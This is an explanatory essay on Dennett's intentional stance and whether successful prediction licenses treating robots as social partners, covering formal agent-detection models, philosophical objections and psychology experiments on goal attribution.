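# Dennett's intentional stance and robots as social partners

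## The three stances and the question they raise about robots

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished it from two other strategies, the physical stance and the design stance, and he refined it over the following decades. People use it on one another constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver who sees a woman glance at a waiting bus and start to run assumes that she wants to catch the bus and believes it is about to leave, and so expects her to cross the road.

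People also predict what animals and machines will do by supposing that they have goals, and they readily do this with robots. A robot that fetches things around the house is easy to predict this way. It may also seem like a helper or even a companion. Whether successful predictions give anyone a reason to treat the robot as a companion is a separate question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

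### Intentionality

The word "intentional" often misleads new readers, because in philosophy intentionality means aboutness (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. Medieval philosophers coined the term from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something. Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, claiming that all and only mental phenomena have intentionality.

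Intentionality is different from doing something on purpose, and broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention is a mental state that helps bring about an action, but that beliefs, hopes, love and hatred have intentionality too. Dennett capitalized the word in 1971 to distinguish the two senses. Taking the intentional stance toward a robot therefore means ascribing to it states that are about things, such as a belief about a cup. This leaves open whether the robot does anything on purpose.

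Aboutness has two peculiarities that matter for prediction. A mental state can be about something that does not exist, as when a person wants a two-ton diamond. How the person thinks of the object also matters. Dennett and Haugeland imagine someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister, unaware that Jones is the Mad Strangler. It does not follow that he hopes the Mad Strangler will marry her. Anyone who predicts behaviour from beliefs therefore has to consider how the believer sees things. Someone who thinks there is milk in the fridge will walk to the fridge even if there is none.

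### The chess computer of 1971

Dennett introduced the stances through a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

One way to find out is to follow the program's instructions by hand, step by step, until they produce the move. This is the design stance, in which one predicts what a thing will do from its design, assuming that every functional part works as designed. The player can ignore what the parts are made of. He can also choose how finely to divide the machine, whether into strategy-generators and consequence-testers or into transistors and switches. People make such predictions all the time. As Dennett (1981) remarks in *True Believers*, almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or if somebody has pumped it full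 of liquid helium, and then one has to go back to physics.

In the physical stance, one predicts an object's behavior from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but that nobody could do it, because there are far too many physical variables. In practice, people take the physical stance toward a computer when something has obviously gone wrong, such as when it is unplugged or flooded. The stance is indispensable for predicting malfunctions, because one cannot foresee them while assuming that the object works properly. Predictions from the physical stance fail when the predictor misjudges the object's state or cannot complete the calculation.

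According to Dennett, by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human player had to predict the machine's moves as he would a human opponent's, by working out the best move available to it and expecting that move. This is the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine will function as designed and that the design is optimal, so that the machine will "choose" the most rational move.

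"Rational" means little here beyond "well suited to its goals". The player asks what the computer's best move would be, given its goals, constraints and information. The goals are checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight. The constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information covers where the pieces stand and might also include facts about the opponent, such as his inability to see four moves ahead or his weakness in exchanges of knights and bishops. Dennett insisted that the computer must have this information in a form that it uses to select a move. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read has the information in it only in a manner of speaking.

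Predictions from the intentional stance can fail in more ways than predictions from the other two. The player may be wrong about what information the machine has or how its goals rank. The position may allow several equally good moves. The player may also be worse at chess than the machine and unable to find the best move. Since he assumes an optimal design, any weakness in the program will mislead him, just as a breakdown misleads someone who assumes that all the parts work. Dennett called these predictions "very precarious", but observed that they came true often enough to be useful at a time when no other method was manageable.

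An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict in this way. The definition leaves open whether the chess computer really has beliefs, a question philosophers still dispute. A person playing against it will expect the same move whether he speaks of its beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal specifications.

### How to make a prediction

Ten years later Dennett wrote the strategy out as a procedure:

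1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, what desires or goals it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs.

There is nothing moral about this "ought". It refers to what a well-designed agent in that position would believe and want.

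Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. Without the restriction to interests, the rule would ascribe too many beliefs. A person in a crowded room, for example, does not normally know the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, although she can see the evidence, because it is of no use to her. The rule still credits systems with slightly too much, since people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation. Even then, most of the beliefs involved are true. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

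We attribute goals by a similar rule. For people, we start with the familiar goals of survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever they believe is a means to those ends, while for a chess program we start with winning.

Dennett's example of a mouse shows how the steps work together. A mouse sees a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and a piece of cheese at the one on the right. We assume that it believes they are there, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat, so we predict that it will go right. We can make this prediction without knowing anything about the mouse's brain or its training in mazes.

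Dennett admitted that in this procedure, attributions of belief and desire depend on each other. If a man stands under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. For living things, Dennett grounded these attributions in natural selection, which gives some assurance that a creature's beliefs and desires suit its needs. For an artefact, that assurance depends on the skill of its designers.

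The method also covers failed predictions. People start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward, but they first adjust the beliefs they ascribed (he must not have heard) or the weights they gave to the goals, and give up rationality last. If predictions keep failing, ascribing beliefs becomes steadily more cumbersome, until they drop the assumption of rationality and fall back on the design stance.

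A successful prediction also doesn't have to pick out a single act. A typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, and narrowing the field to those is already quite useful. Dennett therefore advises using the strategy when there is reason to think the thing is well designed for its purposes and when predicting from its design or physics looks impractical.

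### A robot that brings a cup

Imagine a robot standing in the corner of a living room. Its owner, on the sofa, asks for her tea. The robot turns, rolls to a table across the room, closes its gripper around a cup and brings it to her.

Dennett mentioned household robots in passing in 1981, as systems that would need a richer representation of the world than a thermostat does. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a commentary on his essay for readers interested in AI safety, applies all three stances to a housekeeping robot. One thinks about its gears from the physical stance, its processor and memory or its user interface from the design stance, and what it believes and wants from the intentional stance.

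A technician who takes the physical stance measures the charge in the robot's battery, the grip of its wheels and the weight of a full cup. She can predict that the left wheel will slip on a wet patch of floor and that the robot will swing round. But she could not, in any reasonable time, work out from the currents in its processor that it will fetch the tea.

The design stance requires only something like the manual. Suppose the robot is built to respond to a request by looking up the object on a stored map, planning a path, stopping just short of the table and lowering its arm. Someone who has read the manual can predict each step without knowing anything about the motors. She will be wrong if there is grease on the camera lens, because she has assumed the camera works.

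The owner has probably not read the manual. She assumes that the robot has the goal of bringing her the cup and that it believes the cup is on the table, so she expects it to go to the table. If a chair is in the way, she expects the robot to go round it on one side or the other, although she knows nothing about how it plans a path. Her prediction saves her effort because it covers many different sequences of wheel movements at once.

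Suppose a guest moves the cup to a shelf while the robot is facing the wall. The robot has had no opportunity to find out, so by the rule for ascribing beliefs, the owner should expect it to roll to the table anyway. If it heads straight for the shelf, she will suspect it has information she didn't account for, perhaps from a second camera in the room, before she doubts its rationality. If instead it rolls to the bare table, closes its gripper on nothing and returns to the sofa as if it were carrying the cup, talk of what it wants and believes begins to sound strained. Dennett noticed a similar strain in how people describe ducklings, which follow the first moving object they see after hatching. People will say that the duckling "believes" the object is its mother, but they put the word in quotation marks, and the less adaptable the behaviour, the less literally they mean it.

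### Switching stances, and what might follow

The owner, the reader of the manual and the technician want different things from the robot, so they can describe it differently without disagreeing. One person could take all three roles in an afternoon. Dennett made the same point about the chess computer. A person takes the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it, and can switch at will without "any inconsistencies or inhumanities". He considered the choice of stance pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". A player can always refuse to think of the computer as having goals, but will then lose to it.

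He could be relaxed about this because the stance assumed so little. He wrote that people successfully treat the computer as an intentional system whatever it is made of, whether or not it is conscious, and whatever its position, if any, among moral agents. He granted that ascribing beliefs to an alien creature is a sort of anthropomorphism, but he thought it innocent because it ascribes rationality, perception and action without human feelings and foibles. He left the moral question to another paper and later described a separate personal stance, which adds moral commitment to the intentional stance.

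The word "inhumanities" still raises a moral question. Nobody wrongs a chess computer by opening its case in the middle of a game, but dropping the intentional stance toward a human being is less comfortable. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant who steers a patient by exploiting the patient's habit of doing the opposite of whatever anyone suggests, and Dennett remarked how unlike normal dealings between people this is. If the robot with the cup is like the chess computer, its owner may regard it as a helper at breakfast and as a faulty appliance by lunch, and no one has any complaint. It is less clear that she may switch so freely if the robot is some kind of partner.

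Research on robots closely connects predicting a robot's behaviour with treating it as a social partner. Social robots are designed partly to elicit the intentional stance, according to *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a 2021 study of how to measure people's tendency to adopt it. The study cites earlier findings that link attributing mental states to robots, correctly or not, with greater trust and more helpful behaviour toward them. *I See What You Mean*, a 2012 study of visual attention, proposes that people's readiness to interact socially with an agent depends on whether they believe it has mental states, regardless of whether it does. By contrast, *Seeing Minds in Others*, from 2016, starts from the view that machines have no mental states and that people generally see them as physical things running programmed behaviour. It suggests that when people doubt that an agent's behaviour is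 intentional, they become more likely to take the design stance instead.

These claims describe what people do, and they leave open whether people have good reason to do it. A social partner is someone we treat as a participant in a shared activity or relationship, not merely as an instrument or obstacle. A good reason for treating something in a given way can be called a licence, which may be predictive, cooperative or moral. The owner may have a predictive licence to think of the robot as wanting to bring the cup, because this lets her predict where it will go. A cooperative licence would entitle her to rely on it as she would on someone doing their share of a common task. A moral licence would concern what she owes the robot or what it owes her.

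The inference to test is then that because people predict the robot well by ascribing goals to it, they may treat it as a social partner. Dennett's 1971 argument supports the premise but was never meant to establish the conclusion, so anyone who draws that conclusion has to supply what connects it to the premise.

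## What makes it true that a machine has beliefs and goals

The robot's owner predicts its behaviour well by supposing that it wants to bring her the cup. A sceptic may answer that the robot wants nothing and that she is only talking as if it did. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what it takes for a machine to have a goal. Dennett gave a cautious answer in 1971 and a much bolder one in 1981, and in 1991 he tried to explain in what sense he thought beliefs were real.

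### From useful fictions to true believers

In 1971, Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. Under this definition, whether a thing counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer tries to predict or explain its behaviour.

Dennett's view is close to instrumentalism, the view that a theoretical term can be justified by its usefulness for prediction, whether or not it names anything real. The American philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay that first appeared three decades earlier, called Dennett a self-professed instrumentalist and quoted his description of beliefs as "idealized fictions". Stich retold Dennett's example of two robots built to act like a woman called Mary. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes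 that match Mary's as closely as we like. The other, Sally, runs a program that reaches the same results by a different method. All three do the same things when described in everyday terms, so the beliefs we ascribe to Mary predict both robots' behavior equally well. Stich also saw why this view appealed to Dennett. If we can ascribe a belief to someone without assuming anything about how her brain works, then no discovery in brain science can show that people lack beliefs and so undermine our picture of them as responsible agents.

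In *True Believers*, Dennett dropped his earlier caution and wrote that any system the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He also raised the standard by requiring the strategy to predict the system "reliably and voluminously".

Dennett argued that belief is objective, but that one can discern it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by checking how well the stance predicts. He thought two opposing views of belief were each half right. On one view, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has a virus, because there is a fact inside her about which observers make more or less educated guesses. On the other, it is like asking whether she has style, because the answer depends partly on the interests of the person asking.

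If a believer is something that one needs the intentional stance to predict, then whether something has beliefs seems to depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely does not need to say that it believes the room is cold. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who understand us as completely as the engineer understands the thermostat, and can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, so from their point of view we would seem not to be believers.

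Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a pattern in the world, however good their physics. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Any number of other movements, by him or by other people, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. The Martians would not see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares. Dennett concluded that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would work is a matter of fact.

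### The lectern and the thermostat

If successful prediction is enough, however, even ordinary objects may count as believers. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so this assumption correctly predicts that the lectern will not move.

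Dennett denied that a lectern has beliefs and desires because ascribing them to it didn't help him predict what it would do. He already knew it would do nothing, and he made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, however, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

The thermostat does a little better. If we say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 17, we correctly predict that it will turn on the boiler. But it can have perhaps half a dozen beliefs, and even those credit it with too much, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it believes some quantity is too low and does something to raise it. Attached to other equipment, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal changes.

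Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat step by step. He gave it an eye to recognize shivering people, an ear so that people could tell it how cold they were, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also let it choose its own fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it, and so harder to interpret its states as being about anything but the room's temperature. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and at that point Dennett was willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat. He found no "magic moment" at which real belief begins. Household robots fall somewhere between thermostats and people on this scale.

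### What makes a pattern real

Dennett had said that the Martians would miss a pattern, but he had not explained what makes a pattern real. Dennett (1991) took up that question in *Real Patterns*, using black and white dots as an example.

Dennett had a computer print ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, which together looked like five black bars. He printed the picture six times and had the program add wrong dots in varying proportions. In one copy about 1 per cent of the dots were wrong and the bars were almost perfect, while in another half were wrong and nobody could see any bars.

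Suppose someone has to send one of these pictures to a friend. She can always list every dot in order, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett called this list the bit map. For the nearly perfect picture, she can use far fewer bits by sending the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) and a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots, so nine exceptions take about 90 bits on top of the rule. With a quarter of the dots wrong, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits. With half of them wrong, she saves nothing, because the picture is just noise. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

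Often we don't need an exact copy, and then we can save far more. If the friend only needs to know that the picture shows five bars with some noise, the sender can leave out the exceptions. The friend will be wrong about some dots, but he can allow for that. Dennett compared this with betting. Jones bets on the next dot using a simple rule and expects to lose fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he loses less often but has to work much harder over each bet. Both can get rich, and Jones may well get richer, because he has time to place more bets.

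Dennett used the Game of Life, a simulation invented by the mathematician John Conway, to show how much work an intentional description can save. The simulation runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell will be off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, and applying it predicts every future state exactly. Larger patterns also appear on the grid. One pattern of five cells, called a glider, moves diagonally, and some other patterns destroy gliders.

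In principle, one could build a computer out of such parts and run a chess program on it. The pattern would need about ten trillion cells, and a screen showing it at a millimetre per cell would be three kilometres wide. Somebody who recognized it as a chess player could predict its next move by working out a good move in her head, while somebody using only Conway's rule would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The chess-based prediction could be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine mid-game, but most people would gladly accept that risk to avoid so much calculation.

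The owner of the tea-fetching robot makes the same trade-off. She gets a short description of the robot's beliefs and goals that leaves out what its wheels do, and she accepts that her predictions will be wrong when a wheel slips. On Dennett's account, her description is true of the robot because this trade-off is worthwhile, and it would be worthwhile even if nobody had noticed it.

### How real is that?

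Dennett called his position mild realism and placed it in the middle of a range of views. Jerry Fodor, at one end, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour comes from a matching pattern of structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Paul Churchland, at the other end, expected neuroscience to find a description so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs. Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the observer's interpretation. Donald Davidson, whose view was closest to Dennett's, thought that beliefs are real and that different ways of describing them are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

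Dennett replied to Rorty that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs, but that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. He granted Churchland that a description in terms of neurons would be more accurate, but thought it would probably be so cumbersome that few people would want to switch. He argued against Fodor that orderly behaviour can have causes other than stored rules or goals. Natural selection and learning can produce a creature that follows a wise rule that isn't written anywhere inside it, just as the principles of aerodynamics aren't written in a bird's wing. Similarly, people may say that a chess program wants to get its queen out early when no such goal is stored in it.

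Dennett's disagreement with Davidson has an odd consequence. In his example, Brown and Jones have each worked out what Ella believes and wants, and over the years they have predicted her behavior about equally well. They agree about most things, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can put it down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thought that both patterns could be present in her behavior, and that there might be no deeper fact to show which of them had described her real beliefs.

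Two owners may disagree over whether their robot wants to bring the cup or wants to please whoever asked for it. On Dennett's view, if both descriptions predict the robot's behavior equally well, the question may have no answer. This is easier to accept about a robot than about a person, where it is hard to accept and most people will count it against the theory.

### Agents and devices

One can calculate, at least in simple cases, whether an intentional description of a system is better than a mechanical one. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to do this in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if it is described directly by how it responds to each input, and an agent if it is described by a goal it pursues. They leave out the design stance. Since any system can be described either way, they calculate how probable each kind of description is, given what the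 system has done.

First, one works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device. There are many possible devices, so one takes the probability of the behaviour under each and forms a weighted average. Call the result D. Then one does the same for agents with different goals, assuming that an agent usually takes one of the best actions for its goal but sometimes slips, and calls that average A. If one had no reason beforehand to favour either kind of description, Bayes' rule gives

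P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot's path from its corner to the table has a probability of 0.02 under the agent model and 0.005 under the device model. Both numbers are small because the robot could have taken many other paths, and only their ratio matters. For an observer who started out thinking the two models equally likely, the probability that the robot is an agent is now 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005), or 0.8. An observer who thought beforehand that only one household machine in ten was worth describing as an agent would start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the same path would bring her to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0045), or about 0.31. The path favours the agent model by four to one for both observers, but only the first ends up thinking that the robot is probably an agent.

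In the most general version of the method, each extra bit in a description's length halves its weight. This explains why the intentional stance suits some things and not others. Newton's laws are a shorter account of a falling stone than "it wants to reach the ground", because the stone's supposed goal would leave its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The paper's best example is one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" takes six words.

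An observer with unlimited computing power, like Dennett's Martians, could include in her language of devices a program that works out what any agent would do. The program would carry a single fixed penalty, and she could then describe every agent as a device with no further penalty, so the advantage of talking about goals would be limited for her. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider weights that penalize long calculations, which matter to observers like us because our computing power is limited.

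They tested the method on a small grid in which a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent wants to reach one of the balloons. The calculation overwhelmingly favoured "device" when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and also when it followed the walls, although an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were nearly a thousand to one in favour of "agent". It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36.

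Two other trials show that the result depends on which models are compared. In one, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. A model of an agent with a fixed goal explained this worse than a device model did, but a model of an agent that occasionally switched goals explained it far better than either. In the other, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave it a 0.92 probability of being a device. Neither model explained the movement well, but the method assumes that one of the two is right, so it favoured the one that fit slightly less badly. A high probability of "agent" for a household robot therefore shows only that goals explain its behaviour better than the particular device models included in the comparison.

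In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) later examined how easily one can find *some* goal that fits a system. They imagine a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs. She looks for an imaginary environment and a definition of success in it for which the system behaves in the best possible way to succeed at least once. The environment stands for what the system believes, and the definition of success for what it wants. If she finds such a pair, she can, without inconsistency, treat the system as a rational agent with that belief and that goal.

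They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial. For example, if a system succeeds whatever it does, then anything it does is optimal. This result is a formal version of Dennett's lectern example. Most systems also have many interpretations. In the basic version of the framework, a goal and a set of beliefs can determine a single optimal behaviour only if that behaviour involves no chance. A system that tosses a coin between two actions can be optimal only if both are equally good, and then a system that always chose the same one would be optimal too.

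The framework also yields a rule for updating ascribed beliefs. As new information comes in, the theorist may revise them by Bayes' rule, provided that she also has the system assume it hasn't yet succeeded. This assumption follows from the goal of succeeding at least once. If the robot has already delivered the tea, nothing it does now can affect that goal, so it should plan for the case in which it hasn't. The rule can break down for systems with limited memory.

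McGregor and colleagues do not claim to have formalized everything Dennett meant. But their result shows that having a goal that fits its behavior cannot make a robot an agent, because some goal always fits. The robot must differ from the lectern in how much better the goal predicts its behavior than the alternatives do.

### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) accepted most of this but thought Dennett had been too willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats. He argued that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they bring together episodes that have nothing else in common, which he called the unity condition.

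A sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. We could say that it wants food and thinks food is near, but we can describe every case by mentioning only the chemical. Another animal might get food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The only thing these situations share is that the animal can do something to get food, or that they closely resemble situations where it can. We can't describe what they have in common without mentioning food, which is why we are entitled to say that the animal is after food. The thermostat is like the sea creature, since one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

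The condition also helps us decide which belief or desire to ascribe. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it may want the others to think there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If it calls in situations where the others could use the information in various ways, not just by climbing, the first description is better.

Bennett noticed that Dennett sometimes relied on something like this condition. In one passage Dennett granted that a sufficiently simple mechanical explanation counts against an elaborate one in terms of beliefs. But he never made the condition part of his theory. His reason in *True Believers* was that separating the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as having them would be an endless task unless somebody ended it by decree. He preferred to say that thermostats have hardly any beliefs and people have very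 many.

Dennett and Bennett disagree less than they seem to, because Bennett agreed that the justification for attributing beliefs and goals comes in degrees. He only added that for some things there is no justification at all. Bennett's condition is more useful for robots because a buyer can check it. Suppose one robot follows a magnetic strip to the table whenever it hears the word "tea". Another finds the cup wherever somebody has left it, goes round obstacles and asks for help when it can't reach. On an ordinary afternoon they may do exactly the same thing, but only the second meets Bennett's condition, because the various things it does have nothing in common except that they tend to get the cup to its owner.

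### Stich on irrational believers

The intentional stance assumes that its object is rational, and people often are not. Stich thought it therefore failed as an account of belief. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich concludes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. An astronaut may send his ship into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. We constantly explain mistakes this way, and our ideas of blame and excuse depend on it. But an ideally rational believer never forgets what he knows or draws the wrong conclusion from it, so Stich argued that if we kept to Dennett's notion of belief, we would have to give up these explanations.

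Desires raise the same problem. A man who knows he is badly allergic to chocolate may still want a chocolate bar, even though he should not want one under the rule that people want what they ought to want.

Dennett treated perfect rationality as only a starting point and kept the design stance for extreme cases. Stich replied that we may fall back on the design stance with the insane, but that nobody does so to explain a mistake in arithmetic. Dennett also appealed to natural selection, but Stich pointed out that it favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will have many false beliefs about poison, but a good chance of surviving.

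*True Believers* and *Real Patterns* give a better answer. The pattern of beliefs and goals never fits behaviour perfectly, and someone who uses it expects some errors. When a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about which of them he holds, just as there may be no right way to draw the circuit diagram of a half-melted amplifier. A system can also make mistakes and still be classed as an agent, as in the trial with the blue balloon, where the triangle wasted thirty steps and the calculation still favoured "agent".

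This deals with occasional mistakes but not with regular ones. If the boy forgets to carry the one every time he adds, anyone who knows his habit can predict his wrong answers by thinking about how he does sums. Stich's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. The assumption of rationality gives us a good first guess about a mind, but much of what we know about particular minds is how they go wrong. Robots also make regular mistakes, and an owner who has lived with one for a year probably relies partly on those mistakes to predict what it will do.

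### Searle's borrowed meaning

The American philosopher John Searle raised a different objection. Ink marks on a shopping list mean "milk" only because people use them to mean it. Searle argued that the symbols in a computer likewise have meaning for its programmers and users, while the machine manipulates them without understanding them. On his view, people's thoughts are about things in their own right, whereas a machine's states are about things at most in a derived sense, through the meaning people give them. If he is right, the robot has no belief about the cup, even if we can predict its behavior well by saying that it does.

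Dennett accepted that the robot's meaning is borrowed and replied that ours is too. As Bennett reports the argument, a machine's states are about something only because of what its makers and owners want it for, and an animal's only because of what natural selection shaped them to do. What our own thoughts are about depends on that long process of design, so a robot would be in the same position as we are, with engineers in place of evolution.

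Bennett was not convinced, though he opposes Searle's view too. People ascribed thoughts to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection, so the ascriptions can hardly depend on facts about it. He thought they depend on how an animal's behaviour relates to its surroundings, including those it might have been in. Parts of *True Believers* suggest a similar view. The thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because a wire connects it to that boiler. According to Dennett, our own beliefs about a boiler also depend on our actual connections with the world, though these are vastly richer.

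This second reply seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether evolution resembles an engineer. It also explains why the shopping list is a poor comparison. The list does nothing when the milk runs out, but if somebody moves the cup in front of the robot's camera, the robot updates its record of where the cup is and goes somewhere else. Searle could still insist that none of this is understanding, but Dennett never meant his notion of an intentional system to settle whether a machine understands anything in the way a conscious person does.

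### Block's machine that looks everything up

The American philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone could not be enough. He imagined a machine whose makers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It seems as intelligent as anyone to the person typing, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence belonged to the people who had written the conversations.

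If being a believer just means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, then Block's machine is a believer. The method of Orseau and colleagues gives the same result because it uses only behaviour. It would give a lookup table and a planner exactly the same score if they always did the same things.

*True Believers* comes closest to an answer in its argument about size. Dennett wrote that his test looks shallow but in practice puts "a severe constraint" on what goes on inside a believer. When engineers make a system a little more versatile, so that it can handle perhaps ten per cent more inputs, its internal complexity tends to grow many times over. A brain is small and fast but copes with an almost unlimited variety of situations, so it must have some economical way of representing the world that it can extend to new cases.

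Suppose that a robot chose its actions from a table that stored a response for every possible history of a single minute. Even if the robot could tell apart only 100 situations each second, the table would need 100 to the power of 60, or 10 to the power of 120, entries. The observable universe contains only about 10 to the power of 80 atoms, so nobody will ever meet such a robot. When a real machine copes sensibly with a wide range of situations that its makers did not foresee, we can be confident that it is not looking up its answers.

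Block can fairly say that this misses his point, because he was asking what belief is, and a machine that nobody could build may still show that there is more to belief than behaviour. Dennett's argument shows only that behaviour is excellent evidence of a certain kind of inner organization, not that behaviour is all that matters. The difference matters in practice for robots that do very little. A toy with forty recorded sentences, or a reception robot that greets visitors and gives directions to the lifts, could easily run on a lookup table, and a visitor who talks to it for two minutes may never ask anything that would reveal this.

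## How people infer goals and beliefs from what a robot does

A visitor who asks a reception robot the way to the lifts ascribes a goal to it within seconds, on very little evidence and without stopping to compare models of agents with models of devices. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1940s, at first using pieces of cardboard.

### The fighting triangles

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. The film shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The experimenters had cut the figures out of cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures.

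They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, a man is expecting to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, so the group's answers show how closely viewers agree but not that anyone sees shapes this way spontaneously. Thirty-five of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel traced these judgments to particular movements. The small triangle and the disc seemed to be allies because they arrived, moved about and left together. The large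 triangle seemed strong mainly because it won the fight, and its size probably mattered less. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which movements produce which impressions, and they set aside whether the impressions were correct. The moving shapes in their film were pieces of cardboard with no goals, so people will evidently see goals where there are none if things move in the right way.

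### What infants expect of a ball

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, argued that people will see a goal in any movement that looks like an efficient way of reaching some end, even if they have little experience of human behaviour. Another explanation is that adults have spent years watching other people, and may see a chase between triangles only because it resembles a chase between humans. If Csibra is right, infants should also see goals in efficient movements.

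In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues reported the first of these infant experiments. They relied on infants' tendency to look longer at events they don't expect. An infant watches a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball, again and again, until she loses interest. The experimenters then remove the obstacle. Sometimes the ball jumps as before, and sometimes it goes straight to the other ball.

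Infants of nine and twelve months watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. When the obstacle was gone, they looked longer at the same jump than at a straight path. If they had learned only how the ball moves, the straight path should have surprised them more, because they had never seen it. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available route to the other ball. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump never served any purpose. Infants who had watched this version showed no sign of expecting the straight path.

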